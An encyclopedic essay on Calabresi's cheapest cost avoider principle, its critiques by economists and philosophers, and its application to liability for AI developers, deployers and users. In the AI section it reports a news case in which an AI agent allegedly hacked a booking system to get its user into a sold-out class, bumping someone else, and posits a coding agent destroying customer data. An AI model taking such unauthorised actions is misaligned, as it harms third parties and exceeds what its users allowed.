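# The cheapest cost avoider: Calabresi's liability principle and AI

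## What Calabresi proposed

In the economics of accident law, the cheapest cost avoider is the party best placed to weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of preventing it, and to act on the result. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally make this party bear the loss. The book helped to found the economic analysis of law. Calabresi mostly had car crashes in mind, but lawyers now also use his principle to argue about artificial intelligence, where the developer that built a system, the deployer that put it to work and the user who gave it a task may all have contributed to the same harm.

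### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand test

Tort law sets out when a person who has been harmed can make someone else pay for it, whether or not the two had a contract. A court that awards the victim nothing has also made a choice. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, point out that when the victim of a car crash has to bear the loss, the state has given the injurer an entitlement to be free of liability, and will stop the victim's friends from collecting by force.

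Most of the argument is over two rules, negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay either way. If a driver does everything a careful driver would do and still hits a cyclist, the cyclist bears the loss under negligence and the driver bears it under strict liability.

Strict liability and negligence can lead to the same level of care. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) show this in a simple model where only the injurer can affect the risk. A strictly liable injurer pays for both precautions and accidents, and so chooses the level of care that minimizes the total. Under negligence, the injurer takes exactly the care the court requires, because that is enough to avoid liability and any more would waste money. The two levels match if the court has set its standard correctly.

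Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how to set it, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the size of the loss. A party who omitted the precaution was negligent if

B < PL

With a one in a hundred chance of a $10,000 loss, the expected loss (PL) is $100, so it is negligent to omit a $60 precaution but not a $150 one. Economists apply the formula to each further step of care, though Hand's wording doesn't specify this. Feldman and Frost (1998), in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*, credit the opinion with the first explicit use of cost-benefit analysis to assign tort liability. Hand had warned a few years earlier that these quantities can hardly be estimated numerically, and Calabresi's proposal is in large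 part a response to that difficulty.

### Three kinds of cost

Calabresi called it "axiomatic" that accident law should chiefly reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. Together these are his primary costs. The aim is not to have as few accidents as possible. A speed limit of ten miles an hour would save many lives, but hardly anyone wants one. As Coleman (2005) puts it in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, an accident is worth preventing only when prevention costs less than the expected harm.

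Secondary costs are the burden that losses impose after accidents. A $100,000 loss may ruin one household, while a thousand policyholders paying $100 each will barely notice it. Tertiary costs are the costs of running the system itself, including its courts, lawyers and claims departments.

Reducing one of these costs can raise another. A public fund that paid every victim out of taxes would spread losses widely and cheaply, but it would give a careless manufacturer little reason to take more care. Fitting liability closely to the facts of each accident strengthens that incentive but makes trials longer. Leaving every loss where it falls saves nearly all the administrative expense, and for that reason the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes favored doing so unless shifting the loss brings some clear benefit. But it does nothing to spread losses and gives injurers no reason to take care. Calabresi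 wanted the best overall reduction in these costs within the limits of justice, though Hackney (2014) observes in *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* that Calabresi said little about those limits.

Richard Posner, a fellow founder of the field and Calabresi's long-standing opponent, thinks the middle category confuses transfers with costs. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, Posner (2005) argues that money paid to a victim is a transfer, and that the only real cost of leaving a victim uncompensated is the overhead insurers charge for covering the risk. Calabresi's case for spreading losses needs a further premise, that each dollar lost hurts more than the one before. Calabresi held that premise, and most people probably do. The cheapest cost avoider is a tool for cutting primary costs, so the concept does not depend on it.

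### The party worth bribing

Calabresi's original definition starts from an argument the economist Ronald Coase made in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Coase argued that if people could bargain without cost, they would reach an efficient arrangement no matter whom the law made liable. Calabresi and Melamed stress that this is a demanding condition, which requires perfect knowledge, no obstacles to negotiation, and no trouble from people who withhold their share in the hope that others will pay.

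Suppose that an accident would cost $100, that the injurer could prevent it for $5 and that the victim could prevent it for $50. If the law puts the loss on the injurer, the injurer spends the $5. If the law puts it on the victim, the victim can offer the injurer, say, $10 to take the precaution, and both come out ahead. Either way someone takes the $5 precaution. The law has settled only which of them ends up poorer. (With larger stakes it could also affect the outcome, because what people will pay depends on how rich they are.)

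Pedestrians cannot strike a deal with every driver in the city. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other people affected, bargaining with them and holding them to an agreement. When these costs are high, the loss tends to stay with whoever the law first assigned it to, so that first assignment matters.

On page 135 of the book, Calabresi identified the cheapest cost avoider by imagining that the costs of an accident fell arbitrarily on someone, and asking whom that person would find it most worthwhile to "bribe" to change their behaviour and so reduce those costs as far as possible. In the example, this is the injurer, whose co-operation costs $5. Calabresi included the expense of precautions in the costs to be reduced, so the party worth bribing need not be the one who could prevent the most accidents, if prevention by that party is very expensive.

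### The test of 1972

A judge cannot observe an imaginary bribe, so two years after the book Calabresi and a younger colleague, Jon Hirschoff, recast the definition as a question for a court. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) proposed that the loss should fall on the party "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" between accident costs and avoidance costs, and "to act on that decision once it is made". The court would not decide whether anyone ought to have prevented the accident. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* (2008), see the administrative savings this promised as the core of Calabresi's message.

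The test combines two abilities, judging the risk and acting to reduce it, which may belong to different people. A factory worker may know exactly how a machine behaves but have no power to replace it. Calabresi and Hirschoff acknowledge in a footnote that when the best judge is not the best actor, the court has to weigh their comparative advantages, but they give no scale for doing so. They do say that knowledge counts for little without a real alternative, because the only action that matters is one that reduces the risk. This weighing is the least determinate part of the test, and it gets harder as the knowledge and control are split among more parties.

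Their case against the Hand test begins with the figures used above: a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 or the victim for $50. Under the traditional doctrine of contributory negligence, a victim who had also been careless recovered nothing. An injurer with good foresight can expect that a victim who fails to spend $50 to prevent a $100 accident will count as negligent and lose the case. The injurer therefore skips the $5 precaution, and the victim, facing a $100 loss without compensation, spends the $50. This prevents the accident, but costs $45 more than necessary.

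Abolishing the defence only reverses the problem. If the victim's precaution costs $5 and the injurer's $50, the victim can do nothing, knowing that the injurer will be liable. The efficient version of the Hand test would allow the defence only where the injurer's precaution would have cost more than the victim's. Posner had noticed this refinement too and thought it might be implicit in the cases. Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted to show that even the Hand test, done properly, requires a comparison between the parties. They did not consider the occasional wasted $45 a serious problem.

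They then turned the whole test upside down. Under their "reverse" Hand test the injurer pays for every accident unless the victim could have avoided it for less than it cost, and the injurer pays even then if the injurer could have done so as well. The two rules compare like this:

| Who could have prevented the accident for less than it cost? | Hand test with contributory negligence | Reverse Hand test with its mirror-image defence |
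|---|---|---|
| Only the injurer | Injurer pays | Injurer pays |
| Only the victim | Victim bears the loss | Victim bears the loss |
| Both | Victim bears the loss | Injurer pays |
| Neither | Victim bears the loss | Injurer pays |

With perfect foresight, both rules prevent every accident worth preventing. They differ most visibly in the bottom row. Suppose that preventing a $100 accident would cost the injurer $150 or the victim $120. Nobody should prevent it and nobody will, but someone has to bear the $100 loss, and under the Hand test that is always the victim. Calabresi and Hirschoff argue that efficiency cannot explain why courts preferred that rule to its opposite, since in theory the two are equally efficient. They suspect that views about who deserved to be richer played a part.

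Many rules would work if people had perfect foresight, so the choice between them has to depend on how they perform with the information people really have. Under either Hand rule, a judge or jury must estimate the harm and the cost of the precaution, then declare whether the precaution was worth taking. Under the 1972 test, the court only picks which party bears the loss, and that party decides whether to take the precaution or pay for the accidents. The court can pick the victim. For example, a spectator who takes an unscreened seat at a baseball game may be the better judge of whether the view is worth the occasional stray ball. The chosen party bears the loss even from accidents that were not worth preventing. Calabresi and Hirschoff expected the 1972 test to favour victims more than the Hand test does, because victims usually know less about the risk. They expected it to favour victims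 less than the reverse test would.

Calabresi and Hirschoff also believed that courts would find their question easier to answer than the Hand test. They thought it simpler to see who has better information and more alternatives than to price a lost leg and the machine guard that would have saved it. A court applying the Hand test correctly has to identify the cheaper avoider anyway, as the $45 example shows, and may then get the calculation wrong. Even after the verdict, a defendant who disagrees can carry on as before and pay damages each time. If a public authority is confident that some conduct is not worth its cost, an outright ban with penalties makes more sense. These arguments are plausible, but they rest on Calabresi and Hirschoff's own estimate of how courts would cope, which they offered without evidence from trials.

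Three complications make the test harder to apply. First, leaving a loss on victims because they are the better judges of a risk achieves nothing if their insurers will pay regardless, so the court has to compare the groups that finally bear the cost. Second, courts differ in how they treat exceptions. People who blast rock are nearly always better placed to judge the risk than those whom the blast hurts, and some judges have refused to make an exception for the rare contrary case because arguing over it would cost more than it saved. But in product cases, courts let the manufacturer try to show each time that the user was the better judge. Third, when a product injures a bystander, both maker and user may be better placed than the victim. The bystander should then normally recover from whichever of the two they sue, and that defendant can claim the money back from the cheapest cost avoider.

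### A dangerous medicine

Calabresi and Hirschoff applied the test to a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A maker that gave no warning would normally be liable, but Calabresi and Hirschoff doubted that a warning changes much. Users who read of the risk cannot do a sensible cost-benefit analysis, because they cannot tell which of them will be injured. The maker cannot make today's product any safer, but over time it can compare the cost of the injuries with the cost of research into a safer product or a test to identify the people at risk. No user can make that comparison, so the maker is the cheapest cost avoider.

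Suppose that such a test exists and comes in the box with a clear warning. If the product is a cosmetic with many close substitutes, the user can take the test and buy something else if necessary, so the loss should probably stay with the user. If the product is the only medicine that will save the user's life, the test and warning don't help, because the user has no substitute. Only the maker can still usefully weigh more research against more lost legs. Calabresi and Hirschoff admit that liability might eventually drive companies out of the drug business, but they would rather address that danger with subsidies than by denying the claim.

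This test is very different from a fault test, as the example of a lawnmower shows. Someone who drives a lawnmower along the road may have an excellent reason, and a court would not call them negligent. But they can judge that unusual use better than the manufacturer can, so their strict liability claim against the manufacturer fails. A manufacturer that warns against mowing near rocks, however, knows that people will do it anyway, and should still be liable to a passer-by hit by a flying stone.

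### In the courts

In his 2005 reassessment, Posner counted 60 judicial citations of *The Costs of Accidents* and 951 scholarly ones. Some of the clearest borrowings by judges come from Italy, where the law formally forbids them to quote legal scholars, so the influence can appear only in their reasoning. Pardolesi and Tassone collected several examples.

A schoolgirl was severely injured when she fell against the glass wall of a gymnasium during a supervised exercise. Her parents sued the education ministry, and on 20 January 2003 the Tribunal of Venice ruled in their favour. The court found that the school had used the room contrary to the building's plans and had fitted unbreakable glass only after the accident. It added that its decision was efficient because the cost would fall on the party "in the best position to control the risk and to invest in precautions", whereas the girl could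 have protected herself only by giving up gymnastics. This efficiency argument is Calabresi's, but the ministry was liable because the school had been negligent, and would presumably have lost without the argument.

The principle played a larger part in a 1985 judgment of the Italian Supreme Court. A driver had injured an employee, who missed several months of work. The employer was legally required to keep paying wages and sued the driver to recover them. Two lower courts rejected the claim. No provision settled which of the two should ultimately bear the cost, so the Supreme Court looked to the general principles of the legal system. It found a rule very close to the 1972 test, under which liability belongs with the party whom the lawmaker would consider best able to evaluate the costs of the damage and to choose between those costs and the costs of avoiding it. On that basis, the court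 held that the driver had to pay the wages. But the judges identified the driver as that party by pointing to the driver's unlawful conduct, and made no real comparison of what the driver and the employer could each have known or done.

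## Where economists and philosophers say the principle fails

A court that actually compares the parties, which the Italian judges did not do in 1985, may find that both should have acted, or that neither could have known beforehand which of them was the cheaper avoider. Economists have worked on these problems since the 1970s, often because they wanted to repair the principle, while some philosophers reject the comparison itself.

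### When both parties should act

If two barges are about to collide, either can prevent it by changing course. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, call this alternative care, because the more one party does, the less the other's effort is worth. In the pure case, one party's precaution makes the other's a waste of money, so only the party whose precaution is cheaper should act. In joint care, each party's effort makes the other's more effective. To make up an example, a smoke alarm protects a family only if the maker wires it correctly and the family keeps a battery in it. In symbols, let *l*(*x*, *y*) be the expected loss when the parties spend *x* and *y* on care. Care is joint if the cross-derivative *l*ₓᵧ is negative and alternative if it is positive.

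Calabresi's search for one party suits the barges much better than the smoke alarm. The obvious fix is to combine it with a duty of reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, the maker takes care to avoid liability, and the family takes care because it will bear any remaining loss. The cheapest cost avoider principle is then needed only to decide who bears the residual loss, which comes from accidents that happen even though everyone took reasonable care.

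Even this smaller job has no perfect solution, because the residual loss also depends on activity levels, meaning how much of a risky activity people do, not just how carefully they do it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared two rules for accidents between drivers and pedestrians and called the choice between them "the lesser of two evils". Under negligence, careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents they still cause, so they drive too much. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, drivers pay and drive the right amount, but careful pedestrians can count on compensation and so walk too much.

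No liability rule based only on the loss and the care taken can lead people to both drive and walk the right amount, because each group would have to bear the whole loss and a liability rule can only divide it. Let *y* be the amount of driving, *t* the amount of walking and *l* the expected loss per unit of driving per unit of walking when everyone is careful, so that the total expected loss is *ytl*. If drivers pay *q* of each *l* and pedestrians bear the rest, drivers choose the right *y* only if *q* = *l*, but pedestrians choose the right *t* only if *q* = 0.

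Diamond and Mirrlees had already argued in *On the Assignment of Liability* (1975) that when several people's decisions determine the size of a loss, moving the cost from one person to another will not usually make all of them decide efficiently. Comparing two liability rules therefore usually means comparing two inefficient outcomes. Diamond and Mirrlees thought Calabresi's principle could survive this objection, and they looked for assumptions under which one can tell which outcome is better, to help identify the cheapest cost avoider. This seems right, since Calabresi only needed the best available choice. But a court then has to know how both sides would respond to each rule, which is harder than seeing who had the better information.

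Sometimes it is fairly clear whose activity the law should control. Keeping wild animals is unusual and dangerous, while the neighbours are only going about their lives, so Shavell thinks it makes sense to control the keeper's activity through strict liability. In less clear cases, a tax on driving, added to negligence, could correct both parties' activities. Courts could in theory make mileage part of reasonable care, but they would have to decide how far each person ought to drive. Negligence also misses anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as a firm's research into safer technology. That supports Calabresi's view of the dangerous medicine, where only the maker's research could still reduce the injuries.

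Customers are a special case because they can respond to a risk by not buying. If they know how dangerous each seller's product is, they treat the expected injuries as part of its price, and sellers have reason to take care even without liability. If they misjudge the danger, strict liability with the contributory negligence defence works better, because the price then includes the cost of accidents. Even that rule is inadequate for durable goods such as lawnmowers, because an owner who can count on compensation has no reason to mow less often.

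### When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is

Strangers usually do not know how much a precaution would cost the other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that this can undermine the principle even for the barges, where it ought to work best. In a constructed example, an accident would cause a $100 loss that either of two parties could prevent. Taking care would cost each party either $60 or $90, with equal probability, and each knows only its own cost. After an accident, the court learns both costs and makes the party with the lower cost pay for the loss, or splits the loss if the costs are equal.

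A $60 party that takes no care runs two risks. Half the time the other party's cost is $90, and the $60 party pays the full $100. The other half of the time both have a cost of $60, and if the other party also does nothing, each pays $50. If *p* is the chance that a $60 party takes care, the expected liability from doing nothing is

50 + 25(1 − *p*)

If every $60 party took care (*p* = 1), a $60 party's expected liability for not taking care would be only $50, so it would save money by stopping. If none did (*p* = 0), that liability would be $75, so it would save money by starting. Expected liability equals the $60 cost of care when *p* = 0.6. A $90 party never takes care, because its expected liability is only $25. So each party takes care 30% of the time, and accidents happen in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, although every one was worth preventing. Accidents and precautions together cost $85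 on average. If the law had made one party liable in advance, that party would always have taken care, at an average cost of $75.

A party that takes care pays the whole cost of doing so but also protects the other party from liability, so each is tempted to rely on the other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this the "tragedy of common safety". In their example, each party's cost of care is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the full loss. If the loss is $100, parties take care only when it costs them less than about $38, although total cost would be lowest if both used a cut-off of $50. As a result, accidents happen 38% of the time instead of 25%. The total cost of care and accidents rises only from $50 to about $53, because the extra accidents are fairly expensive to prevent.

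Fines avoid the problem because a regulator can fine a party for omitting a precaution whether or not an accident follows, so nobody escapes the fine through someone else's care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa admit that they assume an ideal regulator and leave out dangers such as capture by private interests. Their regulator must know how the costs of care are distributed and be able to check whether each party took care. The parties also must not bear the accident loss on top of the fine, so victims who could have taken care need insurance. The paper's other solution is to make the cheapest avoider reimburse the other party's precautions. Courts would then have to hear cases about accidents that never happened and decide, for instance, whether a motorist who slowed down had prevented one.

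Calabresi himself gave the best reply. He and the economist Alvin Klevorick suggested in 1985 that the law should put all the liability on one party. This works in the constructed example, but not always. Suppose care cost each party either $10 or $90. Putting all the liability on one party would cost $50 on average. If every $10 party took care instead, and an accident happened only when both parties' costs were $90, the average would be $35. The ordinary rule also does well here, because a $10 party would face an expected liability of at least $50 if it did nothing, so it takes care. The problem is worst when precautions cost nearly as much as the loss.

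Naming a party in advance also requires a way to tell the parties apart, which is easy with a driver and a pedestrian but not with two drivers. The principle therefore works better as a rule about categories of people than as a question courts decide anew after each accident, though each exception courts allow brings back some of the uncertainty.

### Sharing the loss

Calabresi's test puts the whole loss on one party. Economists long thought that any sharing would weaken the incentive to take care. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) avoids this problem by dividing only the residual loss, which is the loss that remains when both parties took care. A party that is careless while the other is careful still bears the whole loss, so both keep their reason to take care, provided that courts set the standard properly. The split affects only how much of each activity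 people do. Posner dismisses Calabresi's claim that dividing damages changes behaviour, but he is referring to rules such as comparative negligence, which divide the loss when both parties were careless.

Carbonara and colleagues break the cheapest cost avoider principle into six factors. Taken one at a time, with everything else equal, they point to these rules:

| Factor | Share the residual loss if | Put it all on one party if |
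|---|---|---|
| Least risk producer | Both activities are about equally risky | One activity is much riskier (that party pays) |
| Cheapest activity avoider | Both activities are about equally valuable | One activity is much less valuable (that party pays) |
| Cheapest risk avoider, which combines the two above | One activity is more valuable but also riskier | One activity is both riskier and less valuable (that party pays) |
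| Best mix of activities | A mixture is safer than a lot of either one | The activities are especially dangerous together |
| Best scale of activities | Both parties gain less and less from doing more | One party gains more and more from doing more (the other pays) |
| Best risk bearer | Both parties are averse to risk | Only one party is averse to risk (the other pays) |

Suppose a truck and a car collide in bad weather although both drivers were careful, and only the car is damaged. The truck's journeys are more valuable than the car's but also more dangerous. Under negligence, the truck driver pays nothing and so drives too much. Under strict liability, the truck driver pays for all the damage, so the car driver has no reason to drive less. Splitting the loss gives both drivers a reason to drive less. On a shooting range, however, splitting losses between shooters and walkers would be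 useless, because the sensible arrangement is to have no walkers there.

Carbonara and colleagues insist that the six factors are parts of Calabresi's principle and leave it "untouched". Calabresi himself argued in the 1990s for dividing losses between faultless parties. But if the factors can point to a 60–40 split, there may be no single cheapest cost avoider, and a court would have to compare the value of a truck's journeys with that of a car's. They concede that many of the factors are hard to measure, and treat this as another reason to share the loss. That is persuasive if a wrong split does less damage than putting the whole loss on the wrong party, which is probably true for the truck and the car but not on the shooting range.

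Sharing can also help with precautions when a court cannot tell who could have taken them. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *The Filtering Effect of Sharing Rules*, imagine a $100 accident that only one of the parties could have prevented. There is a 60% chance that it was the injurer and a 40% chance that it was the victim. The precaution costs either $30 or $70, with equal probability.

If the injurer always pays, the injurer prevents every accident within their power, and 40% of accidents still happen. If the parties split the $100 loss 60–40, the injurer faces $60 and the victim $40, so either will spend $30 on prevention but not $70. Now 50% of accidents happen, but preventing each of these would have saved only $30 after the $70 cost of prevention. The average waste therefore falls to $15, from $20 when the injurer always pays. (The paper prints $30 instead of $20 because it multiplies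 by 60% rather than 40%.)

This argument weakens when either party could have prevented the accident, because each is again tempted to rely on the other. In Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's example with evenly spread costs, parties take care only up to about $33 under an equal split, compared with $38 if the court charged the cheaper avoider.

### When the cheapest avoider cannot pay

Liability deters people only as far as they have something to lose. Suppose a company with $40 million in assets sells a product that has a 2% chance of causing a $100 million accident. A $600,000 precaution would halve the risk, which makes it worthwhile because it would reduce expected harm by $1 million. But even under strict liability, the company can lose only $40 million. The precaution would therefore reduce its expected liability by only $400,000, so the company would not take it.

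Negligence can work better here. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, taking it removes the company's entire expected liability of $800,000, so the company spends the $600,000. If the company had only $20 million in assets, it would not take the precaution under either rule. *Optimal Assignment of Liabilities*, a theoretical paper on accidents with several injurers and limited liability, favours negligence for the "deep-pocket" party, defined as the one that responds most to financial incentives, and strict liability for the others.

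Calabresi's defenders can answer that this company was never the cheapest cost avoider. The definition requires the avoider to weigh the whole cost of the accident, and a company that would go bankrupt before paying it all has no reason to do so. The law could then look for the next-best avoider that can pay, or require the company to buy insurance. Insurance restores the incentive only if the premium depends on the precautions taken, and Posner points out that government regulation often interferes with pricing by risk. Regulators could also fine the company for omitting the precaution, before any accident happens. A fine of slightly more than $600,000 would be enough, and the company could afford it.

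### Costs or wrongs

In their objections, the economists all accept that accident law exists to reduce costs. Coleman, a philosopher of law and former student of Calabresi's, came to reject that view. The traditional question in a tort case was whether one person should compensate another for a particular harm. Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents as a whole, and treated their costs as the problem. Coleman thinks this new question reshaped tort law more than any of Calabresi's answers did.

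If the aims are to deter and to compensate, it is no longer obvious why injurers should pay their own victims. The person best placed to prevent such accidents may not be a party to the lawsuit. The most direct method would be to fine everyone who takes unjustified risks, including those who hurt nobody, and to pay victims from a public fund. The remaining argument for tort law is that private lawsuits cost less than putting a police officer at every intersection. Posner partly answers the problem of the missing party by arguing that a victim whose crash involved a drunk driver with defective tyres will sue both the driver and the tyre manufacturer. This deals with the practical difficulty, but it doesn't explain why being able to prevent an accident should make someone liable for it.

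Coleman grounds the duty to repair harm in corrective justice. People owe each other duties of care, and someone who causes harm by breaching one owes the victim repair. A bystander who could have prevented an accident by shouting a warning may well have been the cheapest cost avoider, but on Coleman's account owes nothing without a prior duty to the victim. Coleman accepts that society might one day replace tort law with some other way of honouring these duties, but objects that Calabresi's followers judge tort law only as a tool of social policy.

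A defender of Calabresi can reply that someone still has to decide how much care people owe each other, and that it would be strange to ignore costs in deciding. Shavell tentatively suggests that moral ideas about accidents partly reflect practical goals and are partly independent of them. If so, costs can help define the duty of care without explaining why breaching it wrongs someone.

George Fletcher proposed a different moral test in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), based on whether the parties expose each other to similar risks. Victims should recover from anyone who, without an excuse, imposed a risk on them that was greater in degree and different in kind from any they imposed in return. A pilot whose plane crashes into a house must pay, since the people inside posed no comparable danger to the plane. Two pilots who collide in the air had exposed each other to much the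 same risk, so neither pays without some further fault. Fletcher disagrees with Calabresi here, because he would apply this rule even if one pilot could have avoided the collision far more cheaply. The two often agree, though. Shavell thinks the need to control dangerous activities helps explain why people who create one-sided risks should be strictly liable, although he adds that Fletcher would probably not welcome this support for his view.

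Calabresi did make justice a separate standard from cost reduction in *The Costs of Accidents*, and Coleman reads the case for spreading losses as partly an argument from fairness. Negligence leaves the victim with the loss from an accident that was not worth preventing. Since everyone benefits from that policy, it seems fairer to spread the loss. Calabresi also discussed a fund into which equally careless people would pay equally, whether or not they had the bad luck to hurt someone. But Coleman finds the treatment of justice the weakest part of the book, because it never makes clear whether justice limits the pursuit of lower costs or is one more goal to balance against them. Posner considers this vagueness harmless, because Calabresi rarely applied the constraint.

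### Posner's complaint about evidence

Posner was more troubled by how Calabresi had concluded that negligence law was "absurd". He reviewed the book critically in 1970 and, on rereading the review more than thirty years later, largely stood by it. He objected that Calabresi had condemned the fault system without studying how it worked, and had rejected every alternative as well. Calabresi also claimed that replacing fault with workers' compensation had made an "enormous" difference to the number of workplace accidents. Posner replies that later research found no clear effect, and that the change may even have increased injuries by making workers less careful. He also cites studies suggesting that negligence liability does reduce accidents, including car accidents.

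Calabresi had anticipated the complaint, and answered that a society that waited for adequate proof would hardly ever change anything. That is a fair point about reform in general, but it doesn't show that this reform would be an improvement. One of Calabresi's few concrete proposals was "tort fines", which careless victims would also pay. Posner argues that because victims would not receive the fines, the government would have to take over the enforcement that injured people and their lawyers now do.

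Posner nevertheless calls the book a classic. He argues that readers can drop its rejection of the fault system and keep its framework, which gave law professors with no training in economics a way to analyse legal rules. He considers the search for the cheapest cost avoider a justified simplification and a useful starting point.

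## Developer, deployer or user: the American debate

To apply Calabresi's principle to AI, a court or legislature has to compare what the developer, the deployer and the user could each have done. Suppose companies run a coding agent in 10,000 deployments a year, and each deployment has a 1% chance of destroying customers' data worth $50,000. Without precautions, the expected loss is $5 million a year. The developer can fix the fault behind most of these losses, the deployers can keep backups, and the users can check the agent's commands before it runs them. The last two columns add the cost of each precaution to the losses that remain.

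| Precaution | Cost | Losses prevented | Total cost if each loss is $50,000 | Total cost if each loss is $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $5m | $50m |
| Developer's fix | $1m | 80% | $2m | $11m |
| Deployers' backups | $2m | 90% | $2.5m | $7m |
| Users' checks | $6m | 95% | $6.25m | $8.5m |
| Fix and backups together | $3m | 98% | $3.1m | $4m |

When each loss is $50,000, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider, although its fix prevents fewer losses than the other precautions. The users' checks prevent the most losses but cost more than they save. When each loss is $500,000, the deployers are the best single choice, and it is better still if the developer acts too, assuming that the fix and the backups fail independently. If the law then made the developer pay for all the losses, the developer would make the fix, but the deployers would have no reason to keep backups.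 The total cost would be $11 million instead of $4 million, unless the developer could get the deployers to keep backups through its contracts with them.

Real cases lack such figures. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) describes an Australian user who asked an AI agent to get into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The user set the task, but the developer had more influence over how the agent would do it. A company that customized or hosted the agent might also have been able to prevent the hack. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

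### The case for product liability

Nobody can fully trace why a modern AI model produced a particular output. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that courts can still apply existing product liability law by asking whether the developer or the user was in the better position to prevent the harm.

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, compares a user who writes prompts to a company that adds parts to someone else's product. The US Supreme Court considered that situation in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), a case about equipment such as turbines and pumps to which others later added asbestos parts. The Court held, six to three, that the equipment makers had a duty to warn of the danger. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that they would often be better placed than the parts makers to warn about the combined product. Justice Neil Gorsuch,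 dissenting, thought that a product's makers are generally the least-cost avoiders of its risks, which in this case meant the makers of the asbestos parts.

Sharkey cites the case as evidence of a well-established framework, even though courts may disagree about how to apply it. But the disagreement here was about which party was the cheapest cost avoider, the one question the framework is supposed to settle. One party knew more about the combination and the other knew more about the asbestos, and Calabresi and Hirschoff gave no method for weighing such advantages against each other. With an AI agent, there may be four or five parties to compare instead of two.

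Other scholars prefer negligence. Ryan Abbott would judge an autonomous computer by the standard of a reasonable person, and worries that strict liability would slow the adoption of machines that are safer than people. Bryan Choi would hold AI developers to something like a professional malpractice standard. Sharkey replies that the main test for a defective design already resembles negligence, because it balances a product's risks against its usefulness. Claimants could also point to the developer's choices about training data and testing.

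This makes product liability less of a threat to innovation, but it also moves it further from what Calabresi proposed. Under the design test, the court itself has to decide whether a precaution was worthwhile, a calculation that Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted to spare it. For an AI model, this could mean estimating how much another round of training would have cost and how many errors it would have removed.

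Sharkey also values lawsuits for the information they produce. Far more people take a drug after its approval than took it in the trials, so some risks only appear later, and the threat of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to report them. Sharkey thinks tort law could do the same for AI while regulators are still learning what to require. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, is more pessimistic. Society relies heavily on the leading developers to discover the risks of their own models, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse". A company that studies a danger and still releases the model has created evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to study the danger. This worry applies more to negligence than to strict liability, because under strict liability the company pays whether or not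 it knew of the danger.

In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Sharkey now joins Kenneth Abraham in arguing for a mixed system. They think it will usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, or all of it as a service. They would use negligence for some applications and harms, and product liability, strict liability or new legislation for others. Financial advice shows why one rule may not be enough. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. The developer of an AI adviser may well be the cheapest avoider of a calculation error, but nobody in the chain can prevent a market crash. Logue points out that insurers cannot cover a crash because it hits everyone at once.

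A mixed system fits the principle better than a uniform one, since the cheapest avoider of a car crash is unlikely to be the cheapest avoider of a libel. But it can also make liability harder to predict, and parties take the right precautions only if they can predict who will be liable. A general-purpose model may write software, discuss a rash and draft a contract for the same user in one afternoon, and each task could fall under a different rule.

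### Mistakes and malice

Wentworth's *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* distinguishes user error from user malice. The difference matters because a developer can often foresee mistakes and prevent them for everybody with a single design change. If many users of the coding agent delete the wrong folder, adding a confirmation step would probably cost less than relying on 10,000 people to be careful. The users don't want the accident either, so they won't try to get around the safeguard.

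Malicious users will be the cheapest cost avoiders. Jack Solowey, a financial policy analyst, has argued that AI providers are not the least-cost avoiders of securities violations. This seems right for general-purpose models. A manager who asks a model for a cheerful announcement about last quarter's sales knows whether the sales figures are real, and the manager's company can check them. The request looks to the developer just like thousands of honest ones, so the developer could block fraudulent requests only by refusing many harmless ones.

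But a malicious user isn't always the cheapest avoider. Suppose an anonymous user asks a model for software to break into a hospital's computers. This user wants the harm, couldn't pay damages and may be impossible to find, so liability will hardly deter them. If the developer can recognize and refuse most such requests at little expense, the developer is the cheapest avoider, even though the user is far more to blame. The law could let the developer recover the damages from the user, but the user would rarely have the money. Someone who shares Coleman's view of tort law would first ask whether the developer owed the hospital a duty of care.

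### When a better model changes the answer

The discussion so far has assumed that each party's ability to prevent harm is fixed. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a case in which that ability depends on who is liable. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option benefits the expert, but it may harm a third party by more than the expert gains, and that harm may also damage the expert's reputation. Before choosing, the expert can buy advice from an AI model. Some of its answers are hallucinations, which seem plausible but are unfounded, and the paper assumes that these are right only half the time. The expert can pay to check an answer, but checking exposes only some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make its model more reliable, but the expert cannot see whether it has done so.

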